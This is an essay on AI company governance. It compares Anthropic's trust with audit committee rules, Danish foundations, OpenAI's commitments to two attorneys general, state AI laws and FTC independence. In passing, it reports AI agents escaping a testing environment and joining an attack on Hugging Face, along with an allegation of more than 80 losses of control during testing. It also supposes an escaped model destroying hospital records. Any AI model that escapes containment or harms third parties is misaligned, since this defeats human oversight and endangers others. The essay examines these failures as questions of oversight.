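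If a company has no audit committee, its whole board counts as the committee and every director must pass the independence test, as Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* explains. Under this rule, Anthropic would need a separate audit committee because its chief executive and president are both directors and would fail the test.

Faegre Baker Daniels (2003) noted that a company needs only one independent audit committee member at its public offering. The SEC's rule then allows 90 days for a majority of the committee to be independent and a year for all of it. Anthropic's registration took effect on 18 November 2026, so its deadlines fall in mid-February and November 2027.

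The trustees might gain more from an audit committee's powers than from its definition of independence. The committee hires and oversees the outside auditor, can employ its own lawyers and advisers, and receives employees' anonymous complaints about accounting. The company must pay for all of this. Anthropic's published descriptions of the Trust don't mention a budget for outside experts.

### Danish foundations and their public supervisor

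Denmark has long had companies owned or controlled by commercial foundations (*erhvervsdrivende fonde*), including some of the country's largest businesses. The *2024 Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe*, from Philea, an association of European foundations, gives the definition that Parliament wrote into law in 2014. A foundation is a self-governing legal entity with its own assets, which the founder has irrevocably given up. It supports one or more stated purposes, usually for at least ten years, and has an independent board.

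The word "irrevocably" marks the biggest difference from the Trust. It also appears in the official Danish text of the current Act, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*. A Danish founder can't take back the gift by any vote, but Anthropic's founders apparently can take back the Trust's power with their employees' help.

Danish founders can still keep some influence, but a foundation's statutes must list any special rights of the founder, along with its purpose, its assets and the number of board members, which must be at least three. Philanthropy Advocacy's *2020 Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe, Denmark* (2021) adds that the Danish Business Authority, a government agency, reviews the foundation, although the founder doesn't need its approval to set one up. The authority must consent to later changes in the statutes and can remove unfit board members,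 whereas a purpose trust in Delaware has no such supervisor.

The Act also provides for a committee that publishes recommendations on how to run these foundations. *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, by the Danish law firm HjulmandKaptain, describes the committee's principle that a board's only duty is to the foundation's interests. Anthropic's trustees have a more divided job because they must see that the company combines profit with its mission.

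Such a foundation can use its power, as the Novo Nordisk Foundation did in October 2025. It holds most of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk, and when it disagreed with the company's directors about who should be on the board, the chair and six other independent directors left. Anthropic's Trust has never removed a director.

But the new chair of the company was Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had earlier been the company's chief executive. Danish law focuses on independence from the founder, which does little to separate a foundation from the company's former managers. Much of the foundation's wealth is also Novo Nordisk stock, so it is not financially disinterested in Anthropic's sense. Its board members may own none themselves, but a fall in the share price leaves the foundation with less to give away. Anthropic's design is stricter on this point, because Class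 T stock has no economic value.

### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which gave public officials legal authority over it that they have never had over Anthropic. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had bargaining power because they could object. Anthropic was a for-profit company from the start and did not need approval from an attorney general to create or change the Trust.

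Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This goes further than Anthropic's legal form, in which directors balance the mission against returns even when deciding whether a model is safe.

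OpenAI's safety and security committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt the release of a model, even if the model falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's trustees can only advise against a release or ask directors to intervene. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the for-profit company, but he can attend its board meetings and see the papers its directors receive. No published description of Anthropic's trust mentions a comparable right for its trustees.

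The attorney general has the most power over changes to OpenAI's governance, the area where the Trust's own arrangements are weakest. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a new mission or a reduction in its power to appoint directors. The state can hire experts to review the change at the nonprofit's expense. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement alone. If Anthropic's founders had made the same commitments, they would have had to notify a public official three weeks before beginning an override.

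The nonprofit's board may still give up the stock that lets it appoint directors, because the notice requirement doesn't include a veto. If the board gave up the stock, several of the nonprofit's other protections would lapse. As with audit committees, the for-profit's board judges whether its own directors are independent.

A coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits had wanted more than this. It asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to a separate, independent nonprofit (CalMatters, 2025). The coalition's worry about conflicts of interest was reasonable, because most directors of the nonprofit also govern the company they oversee. According to the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the for-profit's board in late 2026.

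One of those two is Paul Christiano, who was among Anthropic's first trustees. OpenAI appointed him on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before its deadline for naming a second director who served only the nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Anthropic has not published a statement this blunt from a serving trustee. Christiano also thought the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is a good standard for the Trust too.

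There is at least some evidence that OpenAI's committee acts. In a September 2026 review of the commitments, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, quoted Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that nobody had resisted, and that its requests for more data had led to other delays. Outsiders know this because Kolter had to answer questions in court, which no Anthropic trustee has yet had to do.

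The committee's formal power did not prevent OpenAI's worst known failure. In July 2026, about 700 of its AI agents escaped a testing environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but decided the tests didn't need to stop. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs, and found no public evidence that the committee had dedicated staff. A power to halt releases is also poorly suited to this case, because the agents did the damage during testing.

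California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* named the nonprofit as a defendant alongside the company it is supposed to oversee. He alleged that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that the company had published detailed reports and would keep working with the attorney general's office (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

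The complaint relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Both apply to businesses generally, so California could sue Anthropic under them too. OpenAI's commitments add an official who can act on its governance before anyone is harmed.

### What the state AI laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent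 audits of these companies, starting in 2028 (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

None of these duties requires a company to have independent directors or trustees. California requires developers to describe the internal governance that ensures they follow their frameworks, but each developer chooses its own governance. Anthropic could abolish the Trust and still comply, as long as it described its new arrangements accurately.

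SB 53 helps the directors elected by the trustees. A large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. These directors should therefore hear about a serious complaint within three months. The law does not entitle the trustees to the reports, because they are not directors.

The Illinois audits come closest to independent oversight, but an auditor whom managers can hire and replace has a reason to please them. Congress addressed this problem in 2002, when section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the audit committee responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. Unless the Illinois law assigns the choice to someone else, Anthropic's executives could select the firm that checks their safety work. The trustees or the board's safety and risk committee would be better placed to choose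 the firm, and Anthropic could give them that job without a new law.

### Who can sue over a public benefit corporation's duties

Only stockholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests they must weigh. Under Section 367 of the state's corporation law, the stockholders who sue must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less.

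Going public made such a suit far easier to bring. Before, a plaintiff needed a 2% stake, worth about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. Now thousands of funds and wealthy individuals could buy the necessary shares within hours. Amazon and Google could also sue, because nonvoting shares count toward the requirement.

The Trust almost certainly couldn't sue alone to enforce the public benefit. It owns one share with no economic value, far below the threshold of 2% of the company or $2 million. The trustees could join a suit with larger stockholders or remove the directors they had elected. But if the founders' directors ignored the public benefit, the trustees would need an investor's help to enforce it.

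Delaware law doesn't let members of the public sue over how directors weigh their interests. Section 365 requires directors to consider the interests of people the company affects, but it also provides that directors owe those people no duty on account of the public benefit. A hospital that lost its records to an AI model that escaped during a test could still sue for the damage under ordinary law, but it could not argue in court that Anthropic's directors had given too little weight to safety when they approved the test.

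Even a stockholder who qualified to sue would find the case hard to win. Directors meet the standard if their decision was informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgement could have approved it. Owning the company's stock doesn't by itself make a director interested, unless it would do so at an ordinary corporation. A Trust-elected director with $10 million in shares could therefore vote against a costly safety delay and still count as disinterested for this purpose.

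Delaware's attorney general also has less power over Anthropic than over a nonprofit. The attorney general can ask a court to revoke any company's charter if the company abuses its powers, but that remedy is too drastic to be much use in a dispute about safety tests. The law also requires Anthropic to report to stockholders on its public benefit only once every two years, so its plan to publish a report annually goes beyond its legal duty.

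### Anthropic's trustee rule as a statute

Suppose a legislature took Anthropic's published rules and enacted them with as few changes as possible.

1. No trustee may hold equity in the company or share in its profits.
2. The company may pay trustees only for their time and service.
3. The trustees choose new trustees after consulting the company's directors and chief executive.
4. A trustee serves for one year, and the other trustees may renew the term.
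5. Only the legislature may change these rules.
6. The attorney general may sue to enforce them.

Suppose a trustee's spouse owns $3 million of Anthropic stock, the trustee's charity has applied for a $20 million grant from Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, and the trustee is discussing an executive job at the company. The trustee would comply with clause 1, because the shares belong to the spouse and the grant would go to the charity, and with clause 2, because nobody has paid the trustee for anything except service. The attorney general now has the power to sue, but would have no violation to sue over in this case.

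Clause 5 would stop Anthropic from changing the wording of the independence rule, and clause 6 would provide an enforcer who answers to the public instead of the company's investors. These are real improvements, but they would not broaden a narrow definition enacted by the legislature, and they would make its gaps harder to fix.

A better draft could close most of the gaps with existing rules. Clause 1 could use the approach in US securities law, which often treats shares owned by a spouse or by children at home as a person's own. The rule on job offers could follow section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year after a member of the audit team becomes one of the company's top financial officers. The same waiting period would have kept Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from starting his executive job at Anthropic until August 2027. The charity's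 grant would need a new clause, since section 301 of the act wouldn't cover it.

Clause 2 needs a dollar limit on the fee or an outside check on it, because a fee of $500,000 a year would satisfy both the clause and section 301. Publishing the amount would be the simplest remedy, and the legislature wouldn't have to guess the right salary for a job that hardly exists elsewhere.

Clauses 3 and 4 would write the Trust's existing practices into law. A majority of trustees could still decline to renew a dissenter, and the attorney general could do nothing because those trustees would have followed the statute. Longer terms and a deadline for filling vacancies would help. The legislature could instead have a public official appoint trustees, which would end self-selection but give politicians a say in who oversees an AI company.

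Clause 5 protects the rules about trustees but not the Trust's right to elect directors. If the founders and employees could still use the override to end that right, they could leave five qualified trustees with nothing to do. The statute would have to protect that right too, or follow the audit committee rule and apply the trustees' test to the whole board whenever a company had no trustees. Under the second option, abolishing the Trust would force Dario and Daniela Amodei to leave the board or give up billions of dollars in shares, so the founders would have little reason to do it.

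The law's effect also depends on which legislature passes it. By long legal custom, the state where a company is incorporated regulates its internal affairs, so Delaware could impose these rules on Anthropic more easily than California could. But a company that dislikes Delaware's law can move, as Tesla did when it reincorporated in Texas in 2024. If Congress made the rules a condition of listing on any US exchange, moving to another state would not avoid them. That condition, however, would not have applied to Anthropic from the Trust's creation in 2023 until November 2026, because it was a private company.

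Even the best-drafted law couldn't give trustees the technical knowledge to question a safety test or make them willing to confront a chief executive they admire. A duty to disclose information would help them only if they knew what to ask for.

### What private design does better

Private founders can act before a scandal. Enron collapsed in December 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following summer, and some companies had until 31 October 2004 to meet the audit committee standards. That was fast for a major reform, but it still took almost three years from the collapse. Anthropic had five trustees by September 2023, more than two years before SB 53 took effect, though it later lost much of this advantage by filling board seats slowly.

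A private body can also choose unusual trustees. Anthropic's board put Christiano, a leading safety researcher, on the first Trust at a time when few government officials could have judged who the leading researchers were. But a private body is also free to leave such people out, and today's trustees include no specialist in AI safety.

There is a good argument for experimenting before legislating. Nobody knew in 2023 whether overseers of an AI company should own stock, sit on its board or be able to stop a release. Anthropic tried trustees who elect directors, while OpenAI ended up with a nonprofit committee that can halt a model. A statute passed then would probably have required every AI company to use the same design. But legislators can learn from the two companies only if the companies disclose how their designs have worked, and the most useful evidence from OpenAI came out in a lawsuit.

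For a company like Anthropic, which has already clashed publicly with the US Department of War, the strongest argument for a private trust is its distance from government. A government that buys AI for military or police use may want fewer limits on it than the public would. Trustees who aren't appointed by politicians are freer to support the company when it refuses. It is harder for them to object if the company gives way, because its leaders can influence their position in ways that officials can't.

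### Repeal, weak penalties and removable overseers

A legislature can repeal rules set by law without the approval of a supermajority of stockholders. In Denmark, the bill *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* proposed to repeal certain requirements on commercial foundations and to move some decisions from the business minister to the Danish Business Authority. These proposals may well be sensible administrative updates, but they illustrate that statutory rules depend on continued support from a legislative majority. Repeal does at least require a public debate and a recorded vote.

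Penalties can be too small to matter. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. By comparison, each of Anthropic's founders could lose about $1 billion on paper from a costly safety delay. An enforcement action could still change a decision through publicity.

Companies can also comply with a rule while defeating its purpose. SB 53 penalises developers that break their own published frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had written a second, narrower framework in May 2026 to comply with the California law and European rules. OpenAI's older framework calls for stopping development when a model reaches critical capabilities, but the group found no such requirement in the new one. Nathan Calvin made a similar complaint about Anthropic's compliance framework, and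 at both companies the legally binding document appears to be weaker than the voluntary one.

Political control of the overseers has become a much larger problem since the summer. Since 1914, federal law had allowed a president to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 because her service didn't fit his administration's priorities. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

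The ruling overturned what was left of a 1935 precedent. Courts had once relied on it to protect members of many multimember agencies from being fired at will, then gradually narrowed it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must be accountable to him, and through him to voters. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, called the decision "grievously wrong".

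NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that by law no party may hold more than three of the FTC's five seats, but a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Trump has done so, and only Republicans remain. This is relevant to concerns about vacancies on Anthropic's Trust, because a statute didn't prevent them at the FTC.

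This matters for AI companies because the FTC is investigating them. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that on 14 October the FTC served legal demands on OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about their safety incidents and safeguards. The president can fire commissioners for what they decide to do with those documents. The threat of firing could discourage a justified case if the president is friendly to the companies, or encourage a weak one if the president is hostile to them.

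Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the Court declined to define how far its reasoning extends, because it considered the FTC an easy case, and that it left the Federal Reserve to a separate ruling. That ruling let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her case continues. The reasoning probably applies to the SEC, which enforces the audit committee rule. It doesn't apply to state officials. Voters elect the attorneys general of California and Delaware, so a president can't dismiss them, though both face pressure from voters.

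A legislature that wanted to protect overseers from presidents could leave them inside the company, as section 301 does, and let state officials enforce the definition of independence. Audit committee members don't exercise the president's power, so *Slaughter* gives the president no authority to remove them. Anthropic could arrange something similar without a new law, because Delaware lets a purpose trust name its own enforcer. The company could give that role to an outside body that has no financial interest in Anthropic and must publish its findings.
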